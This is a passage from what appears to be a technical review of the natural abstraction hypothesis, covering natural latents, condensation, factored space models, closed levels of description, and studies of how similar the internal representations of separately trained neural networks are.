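The theorem allows for errors in mediation and redundancy, but it assumes that the agents agree exactly on the probabilities of the observables. Small disagreements can matter a great deal. Suppose Alice believes that two random strings of a million bits are unrelated, while Bob sees a one-in-a-thousand chance that the second is a copy of the first. Alice's natural latent is then a constant. Bob's records whether the string was copied and, if so, the whole string. His latent has an entropy of about 1,000 bits and satisfies both conditions to within about 0.01 bits, but Alice's contains none of this information. LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* index lists a June 2024 post titled *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, so researchers knew of this kind of weakness before the paper appeared.

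Alice and Bob need to agree only about *X*₁ and *X*₂, which makes the assumption easier to satisfy. An AI system may know far more about fungi than an oak's owner does and still make the same predictions as she does about the tree's overall shape in two photographs. But people would consult such a system mainly about matters it predicts better than they do, and the theorem offers no guarantee in those cases.

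The agents must also divide the world into the same observables. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with two gas-filled pistons that push against each other. The natural latent between two separated patches of gas inside one piston is the combination of temperature, pressure and density. The natural latent between the two pistons is pressure alone, because they can have different temperatures and densities. A latent that is natural over one pair of observables may therefore not be natural over another.

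Some divisions have no natural latent. One example is three flips of a coin with an unknown bias. A natural latent would have to be a function of each flip alone, so it would be either a constant or equivalent to a single flip, and neither makes the flips independent. Similarly, the general properties of dogs are not a natural latent between individual dogs, since a three-legged dog would give the wrong idea of how many legs dogs usually have. Wentworth and Lorell instead compare two large random groups of dogs, either of which gives a good estimate of those properties.

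Grouping observables also limits the errors. The definitions apply to any number of observables, but the error bound grows with that number. In a thousand rolls of a die, a single roll gives little information about the bias. Wentworth and Lorell sometimes use a weaker form of redundancy, which requires only that someone could determine the latent variable with any one observable left out, so any 999 rolls would be enough. This gives a poor error bound, so they recommend splitting the rolls into two batches of 500 instead. Die rolls are easy to group because they are all alike, but grouping is harder for an oak, whose leaves, bark and soil differ, because someone has to decide which parts belong together.

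Wentworth and Lorell answer that many divisions usually give nearly the same natural latent. In a gas near equilibrium, almost any two patches yield the same temperature if they are far enough apart to avoid local interactions. This is convincing for gases, but the paper contains no general theorem about when it holds and no test on an everyday concept such as a tree.

Even if all these assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees only that translation is possible. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, an earlier post in the series, defines "approximately determined" only as low remaining entropy. The theorem doesn't provide the function that translates Bob's variable into Alice's, or show that anyone could compute it in a reasonable time. Wentworth and Lorell say that agents who want to communicate would still have to work out which words refer to natural latents, and over which parts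 of the world.

### The proof that failed and its replacement

The exact bias of Carol's coin failed redundancy, although it seems like the sort of concept the theory should capture. Wentworth and Lorell's original definition was easier for the bias to meet, because it required only that once someone has seen one batch, the other adds little information about the latent variable. They call a variable that meets this weaker condition a stochastic natural latent, and one that meets the condition used so far a deterministic natural latent.

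The coin's bias meets the weaker standard fairly well. Doubling the number of flips narrows the estimate of the bias by a factor of about 1.4, or half a bit, so each of the two redundancy errors is about half a bit, however long the batches are. But the weaker standard also gives a weaker guarantee. In a March 2025 version of the paper, Wentworth and Lorell could show only that Alice's variable was a stochastic function of Bob's, so reproducing it might require adding random noise.

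They hoped to show that this choice didn't matter, because wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one with a comparable error exists too. This is easy to prove when there is no error. After months of work and a $500 bounty, they published a proof of the approximate case in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* in August 2025. They then rewrote their paper with the deterministic definition, believing that it no longer made their results less general.

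The proof was wrong. Harwood and Gillen spent about 20 hours working through it and found that one step, which was supposed to increase the error by at most a small factor, could increase it without limit. The theorems about Alice and Bob still hold because they did not depend on this proof. But it was again unclear how much the stricter definition excluded.

Harwood and Gillen then searched for counterexamples. Among pairs of binary variables, the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. They found a similar ratio for variables with three values, and they nearly proved the conjecture for pairs of fair bits. They considered this moderately strong evidence for the conjecture, although larger variables are much harder to search reliably.

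Lorell obtained a new proof in August 2026 with the help of large language models. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Another researcher, who had independently formalised a version of the conjecture, confirmed that the proof also establishes his version. The proof shows that, for any two observables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error of at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic one. Later versions reduced this factor to 96.

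The result restores the link between the two definitions but has little practical use yet. If a stochastic latent has a total error of 0.01 bits, the result guarantees that a deterministic one exists with an error below 0.96 bits, which is almost no guarantee for a concept that contains one bit. The numerical searches suggest that the true factor is about 2, which would lower the guaranteed error to about 0.02 bits. The new proof is also too complicated to explain why the result is true, and Lorell hopes to find a simpler one.

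### Whether observers choose their abstractions

These theorems don't prove that agents use natural latents, but Wentworth and Lorell offer two informal arguments that they often will. These rely on the fact that a natural latent, where one exists, is both the smallest mediator and the largest redundant variable. The first, which Wentworth had made earlier, is that an agent with limited memory does best to keep what is widely relevant, and the smallest mediator is the smallest summary of that. The second is that an agent that has to cope with missing or unreliable inputs would do well to track whatever it can infer from any of them, which is the largest redundant variable.

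Redundancy would also help explain how babies learn words from so few examples. There are 2^(2^8,000,000) ways to sort one-megabyte images into those that contain a dog and those that don't, yet people settle on nearly the same one even though they see different dogs. Different samples of dogs would yield the same redundant variables.

The argument about memory works less well for dogs. Their general properties include a typical genome of about 1.2 gigabytes, which nobody remembers and few people have measured. People still think of dogs as separate animals that share some general nature, even though they don't know most of what that nature includes. Wentworth and Lorell say they don't yet know why this way of thinking is useful.

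In *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024), Harwood argued that when minds share abstractions, it is almost entirely because the minds are similar. They need similar senses, because a system with a black-and-white camera won't form a concept of blue. They also need similar surroundings and similar limits on memory and computing power. Harwood thought they need similar goals too, and he designed a small game to isolate this condition.

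The game is played on a six-by-six grid of black and white pixels. A player moves a cursor and can flip the colour of any pixel it reaches. One system scores points for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. A second scores points for white pixels around the rim and black ones in the central square. Both see the same grid and face the same pressure to keep their programs short, but Harwood expects the first to develop concepts of "top half" and "bottom half", and the second to develop "rim" and "centre". He says that if the natural abstraction hypothesis applies only to minds with similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical minds have identical concepts.

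In his reply, Wentworth fully accepted only one of the four conditions, that agents need to share most of their environment. He said that agents with different senses need to be more capable before they converge. Humans can't see infrared or radio waves, for example, but they now have concepts of both. He also said that a failure to converge among agents with different goals or limits is the sort of evidence that would refute the hypothesis, provided that the agents' tasks reward general-purpose capability and the agents achieve it. A weaker or more specialised agent would use only part of the discrete set of natural abstractions.

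He still allowed that an agent with exponentially more computing power or data could do without natural abstractions. But he claimed that any reasoning that is both efficient and correct will use them, so nearly all highly capable systems will too.

Harwood's game doesn't meet Wentworth's proviso, since a short program can play it perfectly without being capable of anything else. The definition of a natural latent leads to a similar conclusion. Each round starts from a random grid in which no pixel carries information about another, so the only natural latent between parts of the grid is a constant. The concept "top half" comes from the scoring rule. One commenter pointed out that if both systems played on the same grid, each would have reason to learn the other's concepts to predict its moves. Each player's goals would then be part of the other's environment.

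A harder case is an observer who cares about the position of one particular molecule in a gas. Pressure doesn't reveal where that molecule is, so it seems useful only to those who care about pressure. Wentworth answers that the observer can ignore temperature, pressure and volume but has nothing better to use instead, because nobody with ordinary instruments can predict the molecule's later position any better than these quantities allow.

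This answer relies on the limits of the observer's instruments, and Wentworth has agreed that different sensors could pick out different summaries. He expects the differences to shrink as agents become more capable. In some games, players don't learn what counts as winning until late, so they do better if they start by gathering information and resources useful for many possible aims. An agent in a similar position in the real world has reason to learn many abstractions and to be able to pick up new ones as needed. Wentworth thinks humans have this ability. If an AI system came to care about some strange arrangement of molecules, he believes people could understand the concept once they focused on it.

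That is a weaker form of convergence than the hypothesis first suggested, in which capable minds can learn each other's concepts but may be using different ones at any given time. To know an AI system's goals, researchers would still need to find out which concepts it is using, and might have to check repeatedly during training in case they change. The weaker claim is also harder to test. Without an independent measure of generality, a defender can explain any failure to converge by saying that one of the systems was not general enough.

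Harwood suggested two ways to make the hypothesis more precise. Researchers could measure how much a system's abstractions change as its goals change, and see whether only very contrived goals produce very different abstractions. Or they could try to prove that any agent that succeeds at its goals must use a particular set of abstractions. He had found no work of either kind. The theorem about Alice and Bob does neither, because it takes the observables and Alice's natural latent as given and doesn't explain why either agent would choose them.

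## Other formal accounts of shared concepts and levels of description

Natural latents are one account of when a concept is more than a convenience for the observer. Other researchers start from the resources needed to answer questions, the sources of randomness behind a system, or whether someone can predict a higher level without looking at a lower one.

### Condensation

A natural latent has to account for everything the observables have in common, but many useful concepts account for only part of it. Suppose a machine prints three cards, all in the same colour, red or blue. The first two cards also show the same shape, a circle or a square, and each card has its own letter, A or B. Separate coin tosses decide the colour, the shape and each letter. These cards have no exact natural latent. Knowing the colour doesn't make the first two cards independent, because they still share a shape,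 and the latent can't include the shape because the third card doesn't reveal it.

Sam Eisenstat's 2025 theory of condensation covers such cases. Demski (2025) explains it in *Condensation* with the example of an information desk whose clerks answer questions from notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks one or more questions at once, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The only quantity to minimize is the amount of text the clerk fetches.

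For each of the three cards, the question is what it looks like. The table compares three ways to store the answers. In the last column, the colour notebook has tags for all three cards, the shape notebook has tags for the first and second, and each letter has its own notebook.

| Cards the visitor asks about | Lowest possible cost in bits | Each card stored whole | Everything in one notebook | Colour, shape and letters stored separately |
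|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Third | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| First and second | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| All three | 5 | 8 | 5 | 5 |

Ordinary compression minimizes only the bottom row, where a single notebook does as well as any other arrangement. Only the separate notebooks reach the minimum in every row. In *Condensation and relevance*, Demski (2026) calls this property local relevance, meaning that a small part of the stored information is enough to answer a typical question.

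In the mathematical version, the answers are random variables, the notebooks are latent variables, and entropy replaces the amount of text. A clerk who fetches one notebook also fetches any notebook that has all the same tags and more, so the theory counts only the entropy each notebook adds to those. This total cannot be lower than the joint entropy of the answers. A condensation is perfect if the total equals the joint entropy for every set of questions.

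Eisenstat proved that any two perfect condensations of the same variables match, and that nearly perfect ones approximately match. The match is between groups of notebooks. One desk's second notebook might record the shape, while another's records whether the cards show one of the combinations "red circle" and "blue square". A reader can work out the shape from that second record only if they also know the colour. The second notebooks differ, but each desk's colour notebook and second notebook together contain the same information.

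Under perfect condensation, everything in the notebooks used to answer a question can be worked out from the answer. Every latent variable must therefore be redundant across all the answers it helps to give. Even two fair bits that agree 75% of the time can't meet this condition, just as they have no exact natural latent.

In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat (2026) uses a looser condition, requiring only that any large enough number of the relevant observations nearly determine each latent variable. One example is a collection of dice with unknown biases, where each observation is the sum of two rolls and each die contributes to many observations. If the latent variables have sufficiently different sets of tags, they match one to one between two good condensations. Otherwise, a few latent variables in one condensation determine each latent variable in the other.

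Eisenstat calls his dice example artificial and would like more natural ones. He sees reasons to think the colours at different points of a visual scene often won't meet even the looser condition. A photograph of a tree, for example, has structure at many scales. An observer should be able to infer the tree's overall shape without seeing one branch, but this is harder if the branch is nearly as large as the tree.

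Demski himself has doubts about the information desk. The theory ignores the amount of computation required, and its rule about fetching every notebook with a matching tag seems artificial to him. If a clerk could choose freely what to fetch, the most efficient system would store a separate compressed answer for every possible question, with no shared concepts at all. He thinks a better theory might balance the work of fetching against the space needed for storage. The match also depends on which questions the desk has to answer. Demski prefers to call the given variables questions rather than observations because dividing experience into variables already imposes concepts on it.

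*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) computed the cost for concepts taken from small language models. Kirchner used three methods to find directions in a network's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions, only a few of which are active for any one input. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the activity varies most. Random directions served as a control. He turned each direction into a yes-or-no concept and tagged it with the word positions it correlated with.

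On artificial data with seven shared yes-or-no concepts, the sparse autoencoder got 86% of the way to the best possible score. It also did best on the openings of children's stories, in both a small four-layer network and GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Principal component analysis did best when the shared concept was which of 50 words had appeared first. The autoencoder used its few concepts for single words, such as "the word is gym", whereas the principal components split the 50 words into broad groups. On random stretches of web text, no method did noticeably better than storing each word separately.

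These results show that the cost can rank methods of finding concepts, but Kirchner did not test the theorem that two good condensations match. He suggested training two sparse autoencoders from different random starting points and comparing their concepts. This would test whether the autoencoders agree about one network, but testing the natural abstraction hypothesis would require comparing separately trained networks.

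### Factored space models

Condensation describes how concepts share information, but not which concepts cause others. Researchers usually represent causation with a causal graph, whose arrows lead from causes to effects. The arrows determine which variables are independent once others are known.

In *Factored space models*, Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) showed that causal graphs can misrepresent which variables are related when one variable is an exact function of others, as a high-level summary is of the details below it. For example, a gas's temperature is determined by the average energy of its molecules, and a thermometer measures that temperature with random error. Once the temperature is known, the individual energies give no further information about the thermometer's reading, and once all the energies are known, the temperature gives none either. In a causal graph, these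 two facts together would wrongly imply that the reading is unrelated to the gas.

Garrabrant and colleagues start instead from a set of independent factors that produce all the randomness in the system. If the molecules' energies are independent, the factors here are the energy of each molecule and the thermometer's error. A variable's history is the smallest set of factors that determines it. The temperature's history contains every molecule's energy, and the reading's history also contains the thermometer's error.

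One variable comes before another if its history is part of the other's. The energy of any single molecule therefore comes before the temperature, which comes before the reading. The temperature and the complete list of energies have the same history, so neither comes strictly before the other. Both levels are in the same model, whereas causal abstraction, an older approach that researchers have applied to neural networks, uses a separate causal model for each level and a map between them.

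Two variables are structurally independent if their histories have no factor in common. The main theorem is that this holds exactly when the variables are statistically independent for every choice of the factors' probabilities. For example, suppose we flip two fair coins and ask whether they match. The first coin gives no information about the answer, but only because the second coin is exactly fair. If the second coin landed heads 51% of the time, the first would give a little information. So the first coin and the answer are not structurally independent, though the two coins are.

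The theorem also covers independence given a third variable, although the definition of a history then needs an extra condition. For example, if we know that two coins landed the same way, we can infer the second result from the first, so each coin's history given that fact has to include both coins.

The theory takes the factors as given. The same observed probabilities usually fit many different sets of factors, and always fit a single factor that contains everything. The theory describes how concepts relate but does not favour some high-level variables over others. For example, the average energy of a gas and that of an arbitrary half of its molecules are equally good variables under the theory. The 2024 paper reports no experiments, though Garrabrant and colleagues are interested in using the theory to interpret neural networks.

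### Closed levels

One way to choose a level of description is to require that people can make predictions at that level without details from lower levels. For example, people can predict what a spreadsheet will do without knowing about the electrons in the computer. In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas and colleagues (2024) ask when natural systems have such levels, and whether two organisms of the same species could be said to run the same software.

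Rosas and colleagues defined informational, causal and computational closure. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the idea across the sciences, describes all three informally. A level has informational closure if knowing the details below it doesn't improve predictions of what will happen at that level. It has causal closure if someone can control it without knowing those details. Rosas and colleagues proved that these two conditions are equivalent and that both are stricter than computational closure.

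An imaginary climate with four kinds of day (drizzle, storm, cloud and sun) illustrates what informational closure requires. The table gives the probabilities of tomorrow's weather given today's, with two versions of what follows a storm. The question is whether we can merge drizzle and storm into "rain", and cloud and sun into "dry".

| Today | Drizzle tomorrow | Storm tomorrow | Cloud tomorrow | Sun tomorrow | Rain of either kind |
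|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drizzle | 20% | 50% | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| Storm, version A | 10% | 60% | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| Storm, version B | 10% | 20% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Cloud | 20% | 0% | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Sun | 20% | 0% | 20% | 60% | 20% |

In version A, the chance of rain tomorrow is 70% after any rainy day and 20% after any dry one. The merged weather is a Markov chain, which means that once today's state is known, earlier days don't help predict tomorrow's. It is also closed, because knowing whether today's rain is drizzle or a storm doesn't help predict whether it will rain tomorrow.

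In version B, the merged weather is no longer a Markov chain. A wet spell always starts with drizzle, so after its first day the chance of rain the next day is 70%. If it is still raining on the second day, the rain is a storm with probability 5/7, and the chance of rain on the third day is only about 41%. Someone who knows only that it is raining today could predict tomorrow's weather better by also remembering whether it rained yesterday, and better still by looking at the kind of rain.

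A merged process can be a Markov chain without being closed. Suppose each low-level state contains the results of today's and tomorrow's tosses of a fair coin. Merging the four possible states by today's result leaves two. To someone who sees only today's result, tomorrow's is always a fair toss, so the merged process is a Markov chain. But the low-level state determines tomorrow's result, so the merged process isn't closed.

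The weaker condition, computational closure, uses an ε-machine, which treats two pasts as the same state if they lead to the same predictions about the future. Roughly, a level is computationally closed if its ε-machine can be made by merging states of the lower level's ε-machine. The hidden coin tosses meet this condition because every past of the merged process leads to the same prediction, so its ε-machine has only one state.

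Symmetry is one source of closed levels. Rosas studies it in *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*, which the Shallow Review lists under natural abstractions. For example, someone might turn over one of 100 coins, chosen at random, every minute. Exchanging any two coins makes no difference to this rule, so every arrangement with 60 heads has the same chances of leading to 59 heads (60%) or 61 (40%). The number of heads is therefore closed, and it has only 101 possible values, compared with 2¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements of the coins.

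### Convergence in systems that take actions

Closure concerns different levels of one system. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) uses a similar way of merging states to compare separate systems that behave alike. A transducer is a system with hidden states that responds to each action by producing an output and moving to a new hidden state, both of which may be random. Cifuentes uses transducers to represent the model of the world inside a neural network.

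One of his examples is a transducer that alternates between 0 and 1 while the user chooses "continue", and pauses for a step when the user chooses "stay". Two hidden states are enough. Another transducer with four hidden states behaves identically, and merging those states in pairs gives the two-state version. If every transducer with the same behaviour could be reduced in this way to the same smallest one, networks that had learned the same environment would share that structure.

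Earlier work had shown that this is false for transducers in general but true for two restricted kinds. In a predictive transducer, the hidden state contains no information about the future beyond what past actions and outputs provide. The smallest predictive transducer is the ε-machine. In a linear transducer, the hidden state is a list of numbers, and each action and output updates it by a linear map.

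Two networks never learn exactly the same probabilities, so Cifuentes asked whether the results still hold when the probabilities differ slightly. He measured the error of a reduction by how much it changes the probabilities for a single step, on a scale from 0 to 1. For transducers in general, allowing errors doesn't guarantee a common reduction, because he found a simple behaviour whose transducers can't all be reduced to a common one with an error below 1/2.

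Linear transducers do better, because if a behaviour requires only a finite number of dimensions, the smallest linear transducer for any sufficiently similar behaviour reduces to the smallest one for the original, with an error at most proportional to the difference in behaviour. But the theorem covers only the smallest transducers, and a trained network may well contain more than its behaviour requires.

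The result for predictive transducers depends on how one measures similarity. Two behaviours can be almost identical on average and still differ completely after some very rare sequence of events, in which case their smallest predictive transducers remain far apart. Natural latents have a similar weakness, since a one-in-a-thousand disagreement between Alice and Bob can give them very different latents. Cifuentes restores the result by requiring the behaviours to be similar after every sequence, however unlikely. This condition is hard for two networks to meet because training data contain few rare events.

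Cifuentes ran no experiments, but he cites earlier ones that found structure resembling predictive transducers in the internal activity of transformers, the type of network behind most language models. He knows of none that found linear transducers, but expects networks to tend toward them because their internal activity consists of lists of numbers. He proposes training networks on data from a known linear transducer and looking for that transducer inside them. His theory also predicts that a linear map should translate between networks trained on similar data.

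### Which choices remain

In all these theories, the observer has to choose something: a list of questions for condensation, a set of factors for factored space models, a list of actions and outputs for transducers, and a way of merging states for closure. Many ways of merging states pass the closure test. Merging every state into one always passes, but the resulting level is useless.

The 100 coins show how hard it is to narrow the choice. Whether the number of heads is odd or even is also closed, because it changes every minute. It is also very close to a natural latent between today's arrangement of the coins and tomorrow's, since almost no other information about today's arrangement survives until then. The exact number of heads is more useful for predicting the next few minutes. An observer can also estimate it from a sample of the coins, but one who misses a single coin may have no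 idea whether the number is odd. Which of these concepts an observer would learn depends on how much of the table it can see and how far ahead it needs to predict.

The experiments on trained networks don't yet test the guarantees that matter most for alignment. Kirchner measured how efficiently concepts store information, and the experiments Cifuentes cites tested for a particular structure inside networks. A more direct test would train several networks separately on data from a process with known latent variables, then check whether the networks' concepts match as the theorems imply.

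## How similar the representations of trained networks are

A network's representation of an input is the pattern of internal activity that encodes it, usually a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers for a photograph or a sentence. If many learning systems converge on the same concepts, networks trained separately should represent the same inputs in similar ways. Researchers have tested this on hundreds of pairs of networks, and the results depend on how they define similarity.

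### Four ways to compare two networks

Researchers compare the representations of two networks by giving both networks the same inputs and comparing how each one arranges those inputs. Each representation is a list of numbers, but comparing the lists number by number would be meaningless because they may have different lengths, and the fortieth number in one has no particular connection with the fortieth in the other.

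Nearest-neighbour overlap depends only on which inputs are close together. For each of *n* inputs, the researcher finds the *k* other inputs with the most similar representations in each network, and counts how many are the same in both. The score is the average share:

overlap = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*N*ₖ(*i*) ∩ *N*′ₖ(*i*)| / *k*

Here *N*ₖ(*i*) and *N*′ₖ(*i*) are the neighbours of input *i* in the two networks.

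Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, also depends on how similar each pair of inputs is. The researcher puts the representations in two tables, *X* and *Y*, with one row per input, and subtracts each column's average from that column. The linear version of the score is then

CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

where ‖ ‖ stands for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if one network's arrangement is a rotated and evenly rescaled copy of the other's, and 0 if the two have no linear relation.

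The two measures can disagree. Suppose each of two networks represents six things by a single number:

| | Oak | Beech | Car | Lorry | Cod | Trout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Network B | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 10 | 11 |

Each item has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so the overlap for *k* = 1 is 100%. But network A places the vehicles between the trees and the fish, while network B places the fish between the trees and the vehicles, and the CKA is only 0.25.

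A high overlap shows that two networks represent the same things as most alike, but not that either has a variable for "tree" or that both separate trees from shrubs at the same place. A high CKA shows that the overall arrangements are similar, but a few large contrasts, such as that between trees and vehicles, can account for most of the score.

Stitching tests whether one network can use another's representations. The researcher runs the early layers of one network, passes their output through a small trained adapter, and feeds the result into the later layers of the other. If the combined network still performs well on a task, the early layers supply what the later ones need for it. The adapter has to be simple, because a powerful one could perform much of the computation itself. Even when stitching succeeds with a simple adapter, the two networks may differ in everything the task doesn't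 require.

A researcher can also learn a translation from one network's representations to the other's, then check whether each translated representation matches that network's representation of the same input. Learning the translation is easier with a list of matching examples, but a method described below works without one.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow more capable. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows of real things. Images and texts correspond to the shadows, and the hypothesis is that networks recover the same world from both. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), work on the paper began in early 2023, when it was clear that larger networks trained on more data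 did better at many tasks, but unclear why.

In 2015, Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi stitched together image classifiers trained on different collections of photographs and found that the combined network still performed well. Early layers were more interchangeable than later ones. Later, Huh and colleagues measured nearest-neighbour overlap between the representations of 78 vision networks that differed in architecture, training objective and data. Networks that did well on a wide range of visual tasks had similar representations, while those that did badly differed from these and from one another.

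"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also compared vision networks with language models, using images from Wikipedia and their captions. The score was the overlap between a vision network's arrangement of the images and a language model's arrangement of the captions. Language models that were better at predicting text matched the vision networks more closely, and those that matched more closely also did better at commonsense reasoning and mathematics. This doesn't show that the similarity improves performance, because larger models tend to improve on everything at once.

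Huh and colleagues suggested three causes of this similarity. Each additional task rules out some representations, so fewer remain for a network that has to do many tasks. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one, so two large networks are more likely to both arrive at it. The third cause is simplicity bias, which the Bau Lab's teaching notes list with the other two. Deep networks tend to find simple solutions, and if this tendency is stronger in larger networks, they should arrive at the same ones.

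The argument about size seems to contradict Wentworth's, in which learners converge because they are too small to keep every detail. Both could be right about existing networks, which all have limited capacity. Wentworth's argument doesn't cover a learner with unlimited capacity, but Huh and colleagues would expect one to find the same optimum as other learners.

They acknowledged that different sensors may limit convergence. Touch, for example, conveys the shape of an object but not its colour.

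### Scores that rise with size alone

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) pointed out that larger networks can score higher on some measures of similarity even if their representations have nothing in common.

One reason is width, which is how many numbers each representation contains. If two networks of width *d* produced random, unrelated numbers for *n* inputs, their expected CKA would be about *d*/(*n* + *d*) rather than zero. With 1,024 inputs, this is 0.16 for a width of 195, 0.5 for a width of 1,024, and 0.89 for a width of 8,192. Width also inflates the scores of real representations, although they are not random in this way. Neighbour overlap hardly has this problem. If the networks are unrelated, each of the other 1,023 inputs is equally likely to be among an input's ten nearest, so the expected overlap for *k* = 10 is 10/1,023, or about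 1%, whatever the width.

The other reason is that deeper networks give more chances of a high score by accident. Researchers often don't know which layers to compare, so they try every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Networks with 12 and 32 layers give 384 comparisons, while networks with 24 and 80 layers give 1,920.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the data. They matched each image with a randomly chosen caption, repeated the entire calculation, including the search for the best pair of layers, and did this many times. This gave a threshold τ that unrelated data would exceed only 5% of the time. A score *s* above the threshold then becomes

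calibrated score = (*s* − τ) / (1 − τ)

and any lower score becomes zero. If the threshold is 0.60, for example, a raw score of 0.70 becomes 0.25. On artificial data with no shared structure, the calibrated scores stayed at zero for every width and depth they tried.

They applied this to 1,024 image-caption pairs and 204 pairs of vision and language networks, following the original procedure. The table shows how strongly each similarity measure correlated with the language model's capability.

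| Measure | What it compares | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Similarities between all pairs of inputs | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | How closely one arrangement fits the other after rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | Which ten inputs are nearest | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |
| CKNNA | Similarities between near neighbours only | About 0.87 | About 0.87 |

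Gröger and colleagues concluded that the trend in overall arrangement had come mostly from width and depth, while the trend in neighbours was real. They found the same pattern when they replaced the images with video. The correlation of 0.45 is above zero, but they saw no systematic rise in calibrated CKA as models grew. These correlations also measure only how closely similarity follows capability, so two networks could share few neighbours and still fit the trend perfectly.

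The networks' representations did not match even in the short distances between inputs. A version of CKA that gives weight only to inputs close to one another showed no similarity after calibration. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker hypothesis, which they named after Plato's student Aristotle, that networks converge on which inputs are near each other. The Platonic hypothesis implies this one, because two networks with the same overall arrangement of inputs also have the same neighbours. Gröger and colleagues say the main open question is why networks would converge on neighbours but not on the overall arrangement.

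### Agreement beyond near neighbours

In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues argued in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this comparison had changed two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA covers the whole arrangement and depends on distances. Networks' representations might therefore share large-scale structure even if the distances don't match.

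To test this, they needed a measure that covers the whole arrangement without comparing distances, so they used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. To build it, a program repeatedly adds the shortest link between two inputs that are not yet connected, even indirectly. The score is the share of links that appear in both networks' spanning trees. In the example of the six things, both spanning trees link oak to beech, car to lorry, and cod to trout. Network A also connects the oak and beech pair to the vehicles and the vehicles to the fish, while network B connects the oak and beech pair to the fish and the fish to the vehicles. The networks therefore share three links out of five.

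You et al. used the same 1,024 image-caption pairs and the same kind of calibration. All 204 pairs of networks shared significantly more links than expected from shuffled data, and more capable models generally shared more. The tree score and neighbour overlap ranked the pairs of networks almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.968.

Next they reduced the credit for each shared neighbour or link if its length differed between the two networks. A parameter τ, unrelated to the threshold above, sets how strict this penalty is.

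| τ | Credit for a shared link whose lengths differ by 10% | Neighbour overlap that remains | Tree score that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Stricter settings are bound to lower the scores, and few people would expect separately trained networks to agree on lengths to within 1%. More informatively, the upward trend in scores with capability also flattened, for both neighbours and trees. A similar pattern appeared with video and text.

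The evidence for large-scale agreement is weaker than the scores suggest, because the tree is partly a local measure. It includes the shortest link from each input, and these links make up at least half of the tree. Two networks that give inputs the same nearest neighbours will therefore have similar trees even if they arrange the larger groups differently, as in the example of the six things. A score based only on the links between groups would be a better test. You et al. acknowledge that the tree captures only one kind of large-scale structure.

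### Untrained networks and failed problems

Shuffling the captions shows how similar two unrelated networks would appear, but networks can also be similar for reasons that have nothing to do with learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 language models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, commonsense reasoning and common misconceptions. The trained models had an average CKA of 0.612, while the same models with random weights had an average of 0.864. Neighbour overlap was also higher for the untrained models, at 0.592 compared with 0.435.

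An untrained network with random weights still tends to give similar representations to similar texts. Two such networks arrange the texts in similar ways because they process the same words through the same general type of architecture. Calibration with shuffled data wouldn't remove this similarity, because the similarity depends on giving both networks the same texts. Showing that training makes networks more similar therefore also requires comparing trained networks with untrained ones.

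Usama and Chang's CKA scores are not calibrated, so width may inflate them. Width can't explain their neighbour-overlap result, where chance would give less than 1%. The choice of layers matters more. Their average CKA for the middle layers of trained models is 0.944, higher than the score for untrained networks.

The models' representations were also most similar on the problems the models did worst on. The average CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four of the 14 models solved, compared with 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved. Neighbour overlap showed the same pattern, and so did two models with about 70 billion parameters. The gap was larger in models without instruction tuning (later training that teaches a model to follow requests), at 0.962 compared with 0.827.

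This seems to conflict with the idea that networks converge because they model reality correctly, but both findings could be true. Huh and colleagues compared more capable networks with less capable ones, while Usama and Chang compared problems for a fixed set of networks. The pattern was clear for science and common misconceptions, negligible for commonsense reasoning, and reversed for mathematics, where the score was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work alike, but they say this explanation still needs independent testing.

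The paper also suggests why models' representations might be so similar on problems the models fail to solve. Language models use a mechanism called attention to set how much each word influences the representation of another. On problems that fewer models solved, attention was spread more evenly across the words, which would make the models' representations more alike. This is a correlation, and the paper did not test whether changing the attention changes the similarity.

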